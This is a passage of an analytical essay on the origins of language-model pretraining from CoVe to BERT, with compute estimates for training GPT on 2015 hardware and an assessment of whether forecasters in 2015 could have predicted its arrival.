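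The most likely history combines all three accounts. OpenAI already believed, because of the sentiment neuron, that predicting text teaches a network useful things, and the transformer gave it a better network. Radford then decided to train on general text because of ULMFiT and probably, to a lesser extent, ELMo. *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 2* also describes GPT as a polished combination of earlier ideas with a new architecture, and points out that success in this line of work depended on how closely the pretraining text matched the task. Radford's early doubts about books would have been reasonable, since his best result had come from training and testing on reviews.

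### How many of the five were independent

Devlin may have begun work on BERT before GPT came out in June, but the system he published 122 days after GPT was designed with GPT in mind. Devlin and colleagues presented BERT as an improvement on ELMo and GPT, made the smaller version the same size as GPT so that readers could compare the two, and used the same collection of books.

GPT came partly from OpenAI's own line of research, which went back to April 2017, but the step that made GPT general seems to have depended on other people's results.

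ELMo developed directly from TagLM, and its draft was online before the ULMFiT paper. The ELMo team knew of CoVe and compared the two systems, but had started working with frozen language models several months before CoVe appeared. CoVe was trained on translation rather than language modeling.

ULMFiT also looks independent of the other four. In the interview with Tim Scarfe, *The Dangerous Illusion of AI Coding?*, Howard traces its parts to computer vision and to Merity. He and his students had pretrained networks on medical images by hiding squares for the network to fill in, and had already tried unfreezing layers gradually. Merity supplied the LSTM and, Howard thinks, helped make the Wikipedia data set. Howard then rebuilt the data set because it replaced rare words with an "unknown" marker.

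Three of the five systems, CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT, were independent, and the other two followed. The count depends on which systems are included, since Flair, a language model from the retailer Zalando that works letter by letter, also appeared in this period. Stanford lists Flair at 93.09 on the name-finding test, above both sizes of BERT. The early projects were not entirely separate either, since Józefowicz worked on both the Google model used in TagLM and the sentiment neuron.

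A more serious problem for the Merton reading is that the three independent teams discovered different things. CoVe's features came from translation, and ELMo's stayed frozen. Only ULMFiT fine-tuned a whole language model pretrained on a general corpus. GPT and BERT then extended that method, so among the five systems it had only one independent source. Google's translation team had developed the same method in 2016 but did not apply it to understanding tasks, and OpenAI did not mention the team's paper in the GPT announcement.

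### What had changed by 2017

At least four groups were independently reusing pretrained recurrent networks within a year, which suggests that conditions had improved. Ruder sees the move to pretraining whole networks, which vision researchers had made years earlier, as the shift behind ULMFiT, ELMo and GPT. The example of vision probably encouraged several of the teams, but it cannot explain the date because it was just as available in 2015. Howard was surprised that so few people drew the lesson from a vision paper of about that year, in which a network pretrained on ImageNet set records on a series of unrelated tasks.

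Improvements in software fit the dates better. Google released TensorFlow in November 2015, the month of Dai and Le's paper, and Facebook released PyTorch in January 2017. All five systems ran on one of these two libraries. Howard told Latent Space that when he began planning his course, around 2015 and 2016, there was little software, computers were hard to set up, and people with good results relied on unpublished tricks that others could learn only by joining a laboratory. Better tools would have reduced the working time needed for a speculative experiment. But they helped every branch of deep learning, so they explain a general rise in activity better than this particular cluster.

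Cheaper computation explains less of the timing than one might expect. Howard recalls that ULMFiT's pretraining on Wikipedia took eight hours on one gaming GPU. GPT's pretraining took about 700 times as many GPU-hours. If the teams had all been waiting for a useful run to become affordable, their runs should have been closer in size. TagLM suggests that computation mattered in a different way, because its team could use an expensive model without first persuading anyone to pay for it.

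The transformer cannot have set off the cluster, since CoVe, ELMo and ULMFiT all used LSTMs, as did TagLM, and the sentiment neuron used a close variant. The transformer mattered later, when GPT and BERT turned a promising method into one that beat specialised systems across many tasks. Fine-tuning technique does not explain CoVe or ELMo either, because neither team fine-tuned its pretrained network. ULMFiT probably influenced GPT more by giving OpenAI confidence than by supplying a technique, since OpenAI listed more elaborate methods like ULMFiT's as something to try later.

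The sequence from ULMFiT to GPT to BERT therefore supports research attention as the explanation more than any other. OpenAI and Google, two of the world's best-equipped laboratories, each produced a general system within about five months of seeing a smaller or weaker one succeed. OpenAI had the books, the processors and probably the transformer before January 2018, but if Howard's account is right, it lacked a reason to think that pretraining on general text would work.

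## What a well-funded laboratory could have trained in 2015

Suppose a laboratory had found such a reason in December 2015, a month after Dai and Le's paper. Its directors decided to pretrain one network on books and Wikipedia and fine-tune it on every language understanding task they could find. They could buy any hardware on sale, but they knew only what researchers had published by then.

### Counting the operations

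Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication or one addition. For each token, a network multiplies every weight by some number and adds the result to a sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out the corrections takes about four more. So, as a rule of thumb:

FLOP ≈ 6 × weights × tokens processed

OpenAI worked out GPT's total from the hardware instead:

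8 processors × 30 days × 12 TFLOPS × 0.33 ≈ 0.96 petaflop/s-days

One TFLOPS is a trillion operations a second, and 0.33 is the assumed share of the processors' top speed that the training used. A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP, so training GPT took about 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP. The rule of thumb gives a roughly similar figure of 5.6 to 6.9 × 10^19 FLOP, based on GPT's 117 million weights and 100 passes over 800 to 985 million words. This estimate is a little low because GPT split some words into several tokens, so it trained on more tokens than words.

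BERT trained on a million batches of 131,072 tokens, or 131 billion tokens. The smaller BERT, with 110 million weights, took about 9 × 10^19 FLOP, and the larger one, with 340 million, took about 2.7 × 10^20. These estimates leave out the computation for comparing tokens in the attention layers, but they also count the word vectors as if the network multiplied by all of them for every token, so the two errors partly cancel.

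Dai and Le's run was far smaller. Their recurrent layer had about 6.3 million weights, and the network read 64 million reviews averaging 241 words:

6 × 6.3 million × 64 million × 241 ≈ 6 × 10^17 FLOP

This is about 1/140 of GPT's total. The autoencoder would need twice as much. The main omission is the output layer. If the vocabulary had 50,000 words and the network scored all of them for every prediction, that layer would have 51 million weights, and the language model's total would rise to about 5 × 10^18. GPT therefore took roughly 15 to 140 times as much computation as Dai and Le's language model.

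### GPT on the graphics cards of 2015

The laboratory's best buy would have been Nvidia's GeForce GTX Titan X. TechSpot's *Nvidia GeForce GTX Titan X* gives its release date as 17 March 2015, its price as $999 and its memory as 12 gigabytes. The card has 3,072 cores, each of which can do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle. With the top clock speed of 1,075 MHz given in Legit Reviews' *NVIDIA GeForce GTX Titan X Video Card Review*, that makes:

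3,072 × 2 × 1,075 million ≈ 6.6 TFLOPS

TechPowerUp lists a slightly faster clock, 1,089 MHz, which would raise the card's top speed to 6.7 trillion operations a second. If training used 33% of the top speed, as OpenAI assumed for GPT, each card would do about 2.2 trillion operations a second.

| Training run | Estimated FLOP | Days on one Titan X | Days on 8 cards | Days on 32 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
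| Dai and Le, recurrent layer only | 6 × 10^17 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| BERT with 6 layers | 5 × 10^19 | 280 | 35 | 9 |
| GPT | 8.3 × 10^19 | 440 | 55 | 14 |
| Smaller BERT (12 layers) | 9 × 10^19 | 460 | 57 | 14 |
| Larger BERT (24 layers) | 2.7 × 10^20 | 1,420 | 178 | 44 |

Eight cards cost about $8,000, and a machine built around them could have trained GPT in 55 days instead of 30. At 250 watts each, the cards would have used about 2,600 kilowatt-hours of electricity, costing a few hundred dollars.

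A 12-gigabyte graphics card had enough memory to train GPT or the larger BERT. Training takes 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages, which comes to 1.9 gigabytes for GPT and 5.4 for the larger BERT. The remaining memory has to hold the intermediate results for each batch. If these didn't fit, the laboratory could have processed the batch in smaller parts.

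The 33% is the least certain figure, particularly for an LSTM. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) gives enough detail to estimate the speed of LSTM training a year earlier. Its network translated English into French, passing each English word through 32 million recurrent weights and each French word through another 32 million, plus an output layer of 80 million. Over 7.5 passes through 652 million words, that comes to about 2.2 × 10^18 FLOP. On one graphics card the program handled 1,700 words a second, or 0.76 TFLOPS. On eight cards it handled 6,300 words a second, or only 0.35 TFLOPS per card, because the network was split among the cards, which had to pass results to one another.

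An LSTM program that ran no faster than theirs on one card would have needed about 160 days on eight cards for a run of GPT's size, nearly three times as long as the table suggests. The Titan X was probably faster than the cards they used, so this estimate is probably too high.

### What laboratories were already spending

Several teams had already used a comparable amount of processor time on a single project, or did so soon afterwards.

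| Project | Date | Hardware and time | Processor-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever and colleagues: translation, one model | September 2014 | 8 for about 10 days | 80 |
| The same, five models combined | September 2014 | the same, five times over | 400 |
| Translation with rare words | October 2014 | 8 for 10 to 14 days | 80–112 |
| Jozefowicz and colleagues: language model | February 2016 | 32 for 3 weeks | 672 |
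| Google's pretraining for translation | November 2016 | 32 for 1 week | 224 |
| Britz and colleagues: comparison of translation designs | March 2017 | several hundred runs | over 10,000 |
| *GPT on Titan X cards* | *hypothetical* | *8 for 55 days* | *440* |

The third row comes from *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation* (2014), whose largest LSTMs had six layers.

The closest match is the Google language model that TagLM later reused. Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling*, trained it on 32 Tesla K40 cards, which were older and slower than the Titan X. Matching GPT's total arithmetic in three weeks would have required each K40 to sustain 1.4 TFLOPS, about a third of its rated speed. The LSTM probably sustained less than that. Even so, Google had given the project enough hardware for a run of roughly GPT's size,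 and the project's only reported measure of success was how well the model predicted news sentences.

"Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling" suggests in its introduction that a model able to recognise unlikely sentences may help with understanding tasks such as question answering, translation and summarising. The researchers wrote nearly all of their software in TensorFlow, which was then three months old, so the tools of late 2015 were good enough to train such a model.

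Translation research used even more compute. *Massive Exploration of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Britz, Goldie and colleagues, 2017) used more than 250,000 GPU-hours to compare designs, about 24 times what GPT would have needed on Titan X cards. Quoc Le co-wrote the paper.

Google's production translation system shows how much computation a company would devote to a proven product. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that training took roughly a week, with both the network and the data divided among many processors. *A Challenge Set Approach to Evaluating Machine Translation* (2017) says the system had at least sixteen layers and learned from a hundred to a thousand times as much text as the standard public collection. By the middle of 2017, training some translation systems had taken more computation than training GPT would. *Rethinking LLM Advancement*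 (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites 7.7 × 10^19 FLOP for one of the best systems before the transformer and 1.2 × 10^21 for a combination of several networks.

In 2015, a laboratory like Google's could therefore have paid for GPT's computation from the budget of one ambitious project. A university group with one good machine could have done the computation in two months, though neither would have known how to build GPT.

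### What researchers knew in December 2015

| Ingredient | What it does | First published | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subword units | split rare words into pieces, so a short vocabulary covers any text | 2012; August 2015 for translation | yes |
| Attention on top of a recurrent network | lets the network look back at particular words | September 2014 | yes |
| Adam | sets the size of each weight's correction separately | December 2014 | yes |
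| Residual connections | add a layer's input to its output, so that corrections reach the bottom of a deep network | December 2015 | just |
| Layer normalisation | keeps the numbers inside each layer within a steady range | July 2016 | no |
| Transformer | replaces the recurrent network with attention | June 2017 | no |
| AWD-LSTM | combines several carefully tuned kinds of dropout | August 2017 | no |
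| ULMFiT's fine-tuning methods | preserve what the network learned in pretraining | January 2018 | no |
| BERT's masked training | predicts hidden words from both sides | October 2018 | no |

GPT used the first, third, fourth, fifth and sixth of these. Subword units were the oldest. *An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* (2020) traces them to a method Google's speech recognition team developed to split Japanese and Korean text.

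Devlin and colleagues credit the idea behind masked training to Wilson Taylor, who in 1953 described a test in which people fill in missing words. Anyone could have tried masked training in 2015, but an LSTM would have gained less from it than a transformer did.

Layer normalisation was missing in 2015, but LSTMs can be trained without it. Sutskever and colleagues trained four-layer LSTMs with the simplest training algorithm available, and each extra layer lowered perplexity by nearly 10%. Jozefowicz and colleagues also found large LSTMs relatively easy to train. Layer normalisation matters more for a twelve-layer transformer because, according to Devlin's slides, it and residual connections together keep deep networks trainable. A laboratory that had the transformer in 2015 might have had to invent layer normalisation too, or make do with batch normalisation, a related method from earlier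 that year.

Adam also matters more for a transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that transformers trained with the older algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, improved with size at almost the same rate as with Adam. But training was much less stable, and it hardly worked with batches of more than 128 sequences. A laboratory in 2015 could have used Adam, which had been published the year before.

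### How later knowledge replaces computation

*Algorithmic progress in language models* offers a way to put a price on the missing knowledge. From more than 200 published results, it estimates that the computation needed to predict text to a given standard has halved every 8.4 months since 2012. From December 2015 to GPT's release was 30 months, or 3.6 halvings:

2^(30 ÷ 8.4) ≈ 12

By this estimate, a laboratory using the methods of 2015 would have needed 12 times as much computation as GPT to predict text equally well. That would have taken about 5,200 days on one Titan X, or under eight weeks on a hundred cards costing $100,000 in total. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the multiple could be anywhere from 4 to 100.

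The calculation also assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, when much of the improvement came in one step. Gundlach and colleagues found that most of the smaller changes they tested saved less than half the computation each. Their fitted curves, here with a transformer of roughly the 2017 kind, allow a more direct estimate. With computation C, the removable error is:

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

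Early transformer: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

An LSTM trained with GPT's 8.3 × 10^19 FLOP would have an error of about 1.84 on this measure. The transformer reaches the same error with about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP, nearly 70 times less, which eight Titan X cards could supply in less than a day. This ratio is very sensitive to the exponents. Changing the LSTM's exponent by 0.001, which is within its margin of error, moves the ratio to about 40 or 110, depending on the direction. Both curves are also extrapolated from small networks.

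*Algorithmic progress in language models* cites a finding that a 2017 transformer matched the translation system of Sutskever and colleagues with 61 times less computation. The smaller of the two original transformers took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP to train, according to Sanderson and colleagues, so eight Titan X cards could have trained it in a little over two days.

Later researchers matched or approached BERT's results with much less computation. *How to Train BERT with an Academic Budget* (Izsak et al., 2021) pretrained a model in 24 hours on one server with eight graphics cards, and the model was competitive with the smaller BERT on GLUE. *Cramming* (Geiping and Goldstein, 2022) used one consumer card for one day and still came close to BERT. Some of this reduction came from newer cards, which do lower-precision arithmetic much faster than a Titan X, but a good deal came from better training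 methods.

Better methods can also make up for a shortage of text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the best models trained on the competition's 100 million words averaged 0.78 on a set of GLUE and SuperGLUE tasks, the same as RoBERTa, which was trained on far more text. On MNLI, the ELC-BERT model scored 0.84 and RoBERTa 0.86. But that round did not yet limit how many times a model could go through the text, so these models may have taken a lot of compute to train.

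Choosing better text can save even more computation than improving the model. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* combined the published model designs and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025 and measured the results on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 FLOP, which eight Titan X cards could perform in a week, switching to the newer text helped as much as using 12 times the computation, and switching to the newer designs helped as much as using 3.7 times. The gains overlapped, so making both changes was equivalent to only about 15 times the computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also suggests that what researchers call algorithmic progress may mostly be better data, plus a few changes that help at large scale.

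A laboratory in 2015 could have applied much of this knowledge with the hardware it had. It could have selected good web pages without a transformer, and eight Titan X cards running for 55 days would have provided ample compute by the standards of later recipes.

### A run the laboratory could have made

With what was known in December 2015, the sensible choice was a large LSTM. One of ELMo's size, with a forward and a backward network and 76 million weights between them, would have been within reach. BookCorpus and Wikipedia together held about 3.3 billion words. Ten passes through them would have taken:

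6 × 76 million × 33 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP

On eight Titan X cards, this would have taken ten days at the one-third utilisation assumed above, or 29 days at the single-card speed that Sutskever and colleagues achieved. The estimate leaves out the output layer, but the laboratory could have kept that layer's computation small. Jozefowicz and colleagues trained with a random sample of 8,192 wrong words at each step instead of all 793,471 words in their vocabulary, which cut the output layer's computation about a hundredfold. Versions of this method had existed since 2003.

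First attempts usually fail, so a real project would have needed several times as much computing time as its final run. Even ten such runs at the slower speed would have taken 32 cards ten weeks. The laboratory could have used small trials to check early whether the language model was learning. After two hours on 32 cards, one of the smaller LSTMs that Jozefowicz and colleagues trained beat the previous record for predicting news text.

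The laboratory could have looked for signs of understanding before fine-tuning. OpenAI added the word "very" to the end of film-review sentences and checked whether GPT gave a higher probability to "positive" or "negative" as the next word. The more probable word was correct about 80% of the time. An LSTM in 2015 would probably have done worse, but accuracy clearly above 50% would have been encouraging.

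### The scores it might have reached

Nobody has built this exact system, so the score ranges below are judgements based on the results of the most similar systems. They assume that the laboratory fine-tuned the whole network with a simple recipe and added one attention layer for tasks with two texts.

| Test | Probable range for the 2015 run | Strong result in 2015 | 2018 system |
|---|---|---|---|
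| IMDB film reviews, error | 5.5–7.5% | 6.5% | 4.6% (ULMFiT) |
| SNLI: does one sentence follow from another? | 82–87% | about 83.5% | 89.9% (GPT) |
| MNLI: the same, with more varied text | 69–76% | test did not exist | 82.1% (GPT) |
| SQuAD: find the answer in a passage | 60–80 | test did not exist | 90.9 (larger BERT, development data) |

The IMDB range is the best supported. Dai and Le had already reached 7.24% error with a smaller LSTM, and the laboratory, like them, would presumably also have trained on the unlabelled reviews. ULMFiT's ablations suggest that its tuned dropout and its fine-tuning methods each cut error on held-out reviews by one to two points, and the laboratory would have had neither. It might therefore have matched that year's 6.5% record or narrowly missed it, and a good run could have clearly beaten it.

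For entailment, frozen Skip-Thought vectors had scored 81.5% on SNLI, and a fine-tuned network trained on far more text should have done at least as well. The LSTM in GPT's ablation scored 73.7% on MNLI. Peters and colleagues' purpose-built system scored 77.0% on MNLI and 88.0% on SNLI without ELMo, and GPT scored 82.1% and 89.9%. If MNLI and SNLI scores kept the same relation at lower levels, 73.7% on MNLI would correspond to nearly 87% on SNLI. This is an upper estimate because the ablation drew on two more years of experience with training such networks. When Peters and colleagues fine-tuned ELMo with ULMFiT's techniques, it scored 76.4% on MNLI, and a laboratory without those techniques would probably have done worse.

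The estimate for reading comprehension is the least certain. Devlin and colleagues' left-to-right transformer scored 77.8 on SQuAD, or 84.9 with a new two-way LSTM on top. The 2015 network would have read in both directions, but it would have had to retain the question while processing the passage, with only one attention layer to help. It could have scored almost anywhere between 60 and 80. A network designed for the task and given frozen features would probably have scored several points higher, but would not have met the definition of the arrival.

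The network would likely have set or nearly set a record on film reviews, achieved a respectable and possibly record score on SNLI, and scored disappointingly on reading comprehension. These results would have made a stronger case for general pretraining than either of the 2015 papers did, but the network would probably not have beaten specialised systems across many tasks.

If the laboratory had also had the transformer and layer normalisation, it could have trained GPT in 55 days on eight cards, or a BERT with half the usual number of layers in 35 days. Devlin and colleagues trained a BERT of that size, and it scored 81.9% on MNLI's development data, above the best test score before GPT, which was 80.6%.

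## Whether a forecaster in 2015 could have seen it coming

A laboratory in late 2015 could have afforded GPT's computation, but its directors would have needed some reason to expect a return. Predicting the arrival of pretraining meant getting four things right:

1. Scores on language understanding tests would rise sharply.
2. The rise would come from pretraining on plain text.
3. It would happen by about 2018.
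4. The gain would be roughly as large as the one GPT and BERT achieved.

A forecaster in 2015 could have correctly predicted the rise of language model pretraining while misjudging its cause, and several well-known researchers at the time held views close to this.

### What researchers expected in 2015

In *Deep learning*, a 2015 review in *Nature*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton called neural networks' results on topic classification, sentiment analysis, question answering and translation extremely promising. They expected a large effect on language understanding within a few years, through recurrent networks that learn to attend to one part of a text at a time. They also predicted that unsupervised learning would become far more important in the longer term, since people and animals learn mostly by observing the world. GPT later used unsupervised learning to improve language understanding, but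 they had treated the two as separate prospects.

In his December 2015 essay *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, Manning collected more predictions. LeCun had said in June 2015 that language understanding was the next big step for deep learning. Hinton had said in 2014 that the most exciting work of the next five years would be on understanding text and video. Michael Jordan, a leading machine learning researcher, had said that if he had a billion dollars he would spend it on language processing, but he found the field's results so far much less convincing than those in vision.

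Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, agreed with Jordan about the results. Deep learning had suddenly cut errors by 25% or 50% in speech and object recognition, but its gains in harder language tasks had been modest. "It could easily turn out that this remains the case," he wrote, because dramatic gains might be possible only with signals such as sound and images.

By the standard of Manning's percentages, the sharp rise came with BERT in October 2018, less than three years after he wrote that it might never come. Before GPT, the best system got 19.4% of MNLI's sentence pairs wrong. GPT's error rate was 8% lower than that, and the larger BERT model's was 31% lower. On SWAG, the test of choosing a plausible continuation, BERT cut the best earlier error rate by two-thirds.

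Manning was further off about the method. He thought most of deep learning's gains in language had come from word vectors, and he urged researchers not to settle for using them to gain a couple of percent. He expected deeper networks to help too, especially if they learned to build the meaning of a sentence from its parts. But he also expected language specialists to keep designing the systems, and he quoted with approval a blogger who called generic machine learning "a pretty ridiculous idea", whereas BERT came close to being generic. He mentioned language models only to say that neural networks had greatly improved them.

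The closest things to a forecast of the method are Howard's talk at KDD, in which he recalls predicting an ImageNet for language, and a NIPS reviewer's opinion that Dai and Le's paper was bound to have an impact. Neither Howard nor the reviewer is known to have said when the gain would come or how large it would be.

### The expert survey of 2016

In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, another major machine learning conference. These researchers included Dai, Le and the Skip-Thought team. In May and June 2016, 352 people replied, about a fifth of those contacted. Each of 32 milestones went to a random group of at least 24 respondents, who estimated when AI would reach it.

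In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later compared the forecasts with what happened. The forecast column below gives the year by which the survey's combined answers put the chance at 50%.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | When AI reached it, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Answer simple factual questions, using the internet, better than an expert | 2023 | 2022 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions, using the internet | 2026 | 2022 |
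| Give good answers to questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2022 |
| Write a history essay that would earn high grades at school | 2026 | 2023 |
| Translate as well as an untrained bilingual person | 2024 | not yet in 2023 |
| Handle telephone banking as well as a human operator | 2024 | not yet in 2023 |

The researchers' forecasts for the first four milestones were one to four years too late. Scott Alexander rates the forecasts more highly, partly because he lists the one for the essay as 2023. Grace and colleagues asked some people for the year by which a milestone was as likely as not to be reached, and others for the probability that it would be reached by a given year. They then combined the two sets of answers, which tended to disagree.

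Alexander also suspects that much of the accuracy was luck. When Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, nine of the milestones had already happened or were about to, and the new respondents placed all nine too late. ChatGPT met five of them three months after the survey closed, although respondents had expected them to take four to ten years. Alexander suggests that people name an interval that sounds reasonable for a task of that difficulty, whatever the year. If they did only that, every forecast date would have become six years later between the surveys, but the typical date became three years later.

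The survey's main limitation for someone trying to foresee pretraining is that Grace and colleagues asked when AI would reach each milestone, but not how. A respondent could expect AI to write good history essays by 2026 without having an opinion about language models. The earliest of the combined forecasts for language tasks was seven years away, so the survey gave no sign that 2018 would be special. But it did not rule that out, because judging whether one sentence follows from another is much easier than any milestone in the table.

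Grace and colleagues note that single breakthroughs are unpredictable, but that long-run progress in many technologies has been very regular. On that view, a forecaster in 2015 had a better chance of predicting that scores on understanding tasks would rise than of predicting which method would raise them or in what year.

### Signs that more text would help

The longest-running evidence came from translation. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained language models for their translation system on billions and then trillions of words of plain text. Turchi, Goutte and Cristianini (2012) recount in *Learning Machine Translation from In-domain and Out-of-domain Data* that each doubling of the text improved translation quality by roughly the same amount.

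Turchi and colleagues found the same pattern when they increased the number of translated sentences, up to 18 million pairs. When the test sentences came from the same source as the training data, each doubling added about 1.5 points of BLEU, a translation score, from French to English and 2.1 from Chinese to English. On news text, the gain was about 0.6 points. They saw no sign that the French–English gains were slowing and warned that a moderate increase in data would probably outweigh small improvements to the model.

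They also separated the contribution of plain text, which trains the language model (LM), from that of translated sentences, which train the translation model (TM). With d for the amount of each kind of data, they fitted:

BLEU = a(LM) × log2 d(LM) + a(TM) × log2 d(TM) + remainder

The gain from doubling the translated text was estimated to be about 30% larger than the gain from doubling the plain text. If doubling both adds 1.5 points, plain text accounts for 1.5 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.65 of a point. Because plain text is plentiful, unlike translated sentences, ten doublings of it were a realistic prospect, and they would add 6.5 points if the trend held.

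However, those language models were tables of word-sequence counts. They helped translation systems choose fluent English, but nobody could fine-tune them to classify film reviews. A forecaster would have had to guess that a neural network trained on the same text would learn something more reusable. Dai and Le's experiment with Amazon reviews supported that guess, but only when the additional text was similar to the task's own.

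Progress in predicting words was less encouraging than Manning's remark suggests. In 2013, the makers of the One Billion Word Benchmark set a single-model record on it with a perplexity of 51.3, which still stood in December 2015. Jozefowicz and colleagues lowered the record to 30.0 two months later, so someone forecasting at the end of 2015 would have just missed the best sign that large language models were improving quickly.

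ImageNet's success in vision was evidence for pretraining in general, but it suggested using labelled data, which was the wrong source for language. In 2016, Mou and colleagues got poor results from transfer between language tasks, which made that approach look unpromising.

### Estimating the size of the gain

A forecaster could also have ignored methods and extended the trend in test scores. On the IMDB film reviews, the best credible error rate fell from 7.4% in late 2014 to 6.5% a year later, a cut of 12%. Repeating that cut every year until January 2018 gives:

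6.5 × 0.88^2.1 ≈ 5.0%

ULMFiT's error rate that month was 4.6%, so a forecaster could have predicted most of the improvement on IMDB without knowing how researchers would achieve it. But a trend based on two points is unreliable, and the same approach fails on other tasks. The record on MRPC dated from 2013, so extrapolating from its recent history would have predicted no gain by 2018, when BERT raised the score from 86.0 to 89.3. For most of the other tasks in GLUE, nobody had published the data sets yet, so a forecaster had nothing to extrapolate from.

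A forecaster who gave most weight to the flat scores, Skip-Thought's failure to set records, and Dai and Le's mixed results would have predicted that better purpose-built networks would keep raising scores by a point or two a year. That was a reasonable forecast in 2015, and it was roughly right for two years.

### Scaling curves arrived in December 2017

The missing evidence was a measurement showing that returns to scale were steady enough to plan around. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, supplied it for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Working at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, they divided each training set into portions, each about twice as large as the last, until the largest was hundreds of times the size of the smallest. For each portion they searched for the network size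 that gave the lowest error on held-out data. With m for the amount of training data, the errors followed a power law:

error = α × m^β

The exponent β determines how much error falls each time the training data doubles. In most earlier theory, it was −0.5 or −1. Hestness and colleagues found values between −0.07 and −0.35 on real problems, which means that reducing error takes far more data than the theory implied.

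| Exponent | Fall in error when data doubles | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (common in theory) | 29% | 4 times as much |
| −0.35 (steepest they found) | 22% | 7 times as much |
| −0.128 (translation) | 8% | about 225 times as much |
| −0.07 (shallowest they found) | 5% | about 20,000 times as much |

A forecaster who relied on the theory would have expected far too much from a little more text. A few small experiments might have led them to expect too little, because Hestness and colleagues found that networks with very little data barely do better than guessing and improve steadily only once they have enough. The smallest BERT models later behaved similarly on CoLA.

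They also found that a better architecture lowered the whole curve without making it steeper. This would have been useful to anyone planning a large run in 2015, because it implied that an LSTM would keep improving with more data even if a better design came along later. Gundlach and colleagues have since found that the transformer improves faster than the LSTM as computation grows, so the finding about steepness may not hold across all architectures.

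Hestness and colleagues published their scaling curves the month before ULMFiT appeared. TagLM, the sentiment neuron, CoVe and the anonymous draft of ELMo were already public by then, so the curves could not have prompted any of them.

Some of the evidence was much older. Hestness and colleagues point to a 2001 study in which Michele Banko and Eric Brill used up to a billion words of text to train programs to choose between easily confused words, such as "then" and "than". Any correctly written text contains the answers, so the task needs no labelling and resembles a small version of BERT's hidden-word training. The programs' errors appear to follow a power law, and a speech recognition project had found a similar pattern by early 2016. But even in late 2017, Hestness and colleagues wrote that the field had not settled whether such laws held generally.

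Producing the curves earlier would have taken a lot of computation. The experiments used about 50 years of processor time, about forty times what GPT would have needed on 2015 graphics cards. A study of language modelling alone would have needed less, but a laboratory with that sort of computing budget could have trained the large model instead and looked at the result.

Even in 2015, the curves would have shown only how well a network does the task it was trained on, such as predicting words. A forecaster would still have needed to fine-tune networks to learn whether lower prediction error also led to better answers about entailment or paraphrase.

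### An illustrative estimate

A rough calculation shows how these uncertainties combine. Suppose that in December 2015 a forecaster wants the probability that pretraining will arrive, in the sense defined earlier, by the end of 2018. It is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps succeed:

P = P(someone tries a general corpus) × P(someone scales it up) × P(the recipe works) × P(all this happens by 2018)

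The low and high values here are judgements about what a well-informed person could have defended at the time.

| Step | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pretrains on a general corpus and fine-tunes for understanding tasks | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Someone scales this up to hundreds of processor-days | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| One fine-tuned network beats specialised systems across many tasks | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| All of this happens by the end of 2018 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
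| Product | 0.006 | 0.27 |

The first step looked likely in 2015 because reviewers had already asked both of that year's groups for something close to it, and the text it needed was free. Scaling up was less certain. Google had used 400 processor-days on translation, but a small trial of pretraining might gain only half a point, and researchers might then drop the project.

The value for the recipe is low because a good enough network was missing. A forecaster who knew only the LSTM had to account for the chance that someone would invent a better network or find a way to make the LSTM good enough. History gave mixed evidence about the date. Ten years passed between Bengio's neural language model and word2vec, but vision researchers adopted deep networks within a few years of the 2012 ImageNet result.

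The forecast therefore ranges from less than 1% to 27%. It is about 7% if every step is set to the average of its low and high values. The next table shows how much the forecast changes when one step goes from its low to its high value and the others stay at their averages.

| Step that changes | Result with low value | Result with high value |
|---|---|---|
| Trying a general corpus | 5.8% | 7.8% |
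| Scaling up | 3.7% | 9.9% |
| Finding a recipe that works | 2.7% | 10.9% |
| Finishing by 2018 | 3.4% | 10.2% |

The recipe matters most to the forecast, though only by a little. Whether anyone would try a general corpus hardly matters, because only one team had to try it, and Howard did. OpenAI apparently hesitated over this step until it saw ULMFiT. Such reluctance among well-equipped laboratories instead affects the estimates for scaling up and for the date.

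The simple product is imperfect because the steps share causes. A better architecture would make the recipe more likely to work, and good early results would encourage laboratories to scale up and move faster. A forecaster who thought one likely should therefore have moved several values towards the high column together.

Less ambitious forecasts deserved better odds. ULMFiT did not need the scaling step, and leaving that out raises the average result from 7% to 12%, even before allowing for the fact that text classification is easier than beating specialists at everything. The odds of the full arrival also improved late. In January 2018, after ULMFiT, a forecaster could have treated the first step as certain and used the high value for the rest:

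1 × 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.60 ≈ 29%

GPT appeared five months later. So even a well-informed optimist could have considered the arrival unlikely that year until shortly before it happened.

### Ideas that looked as good in 2015

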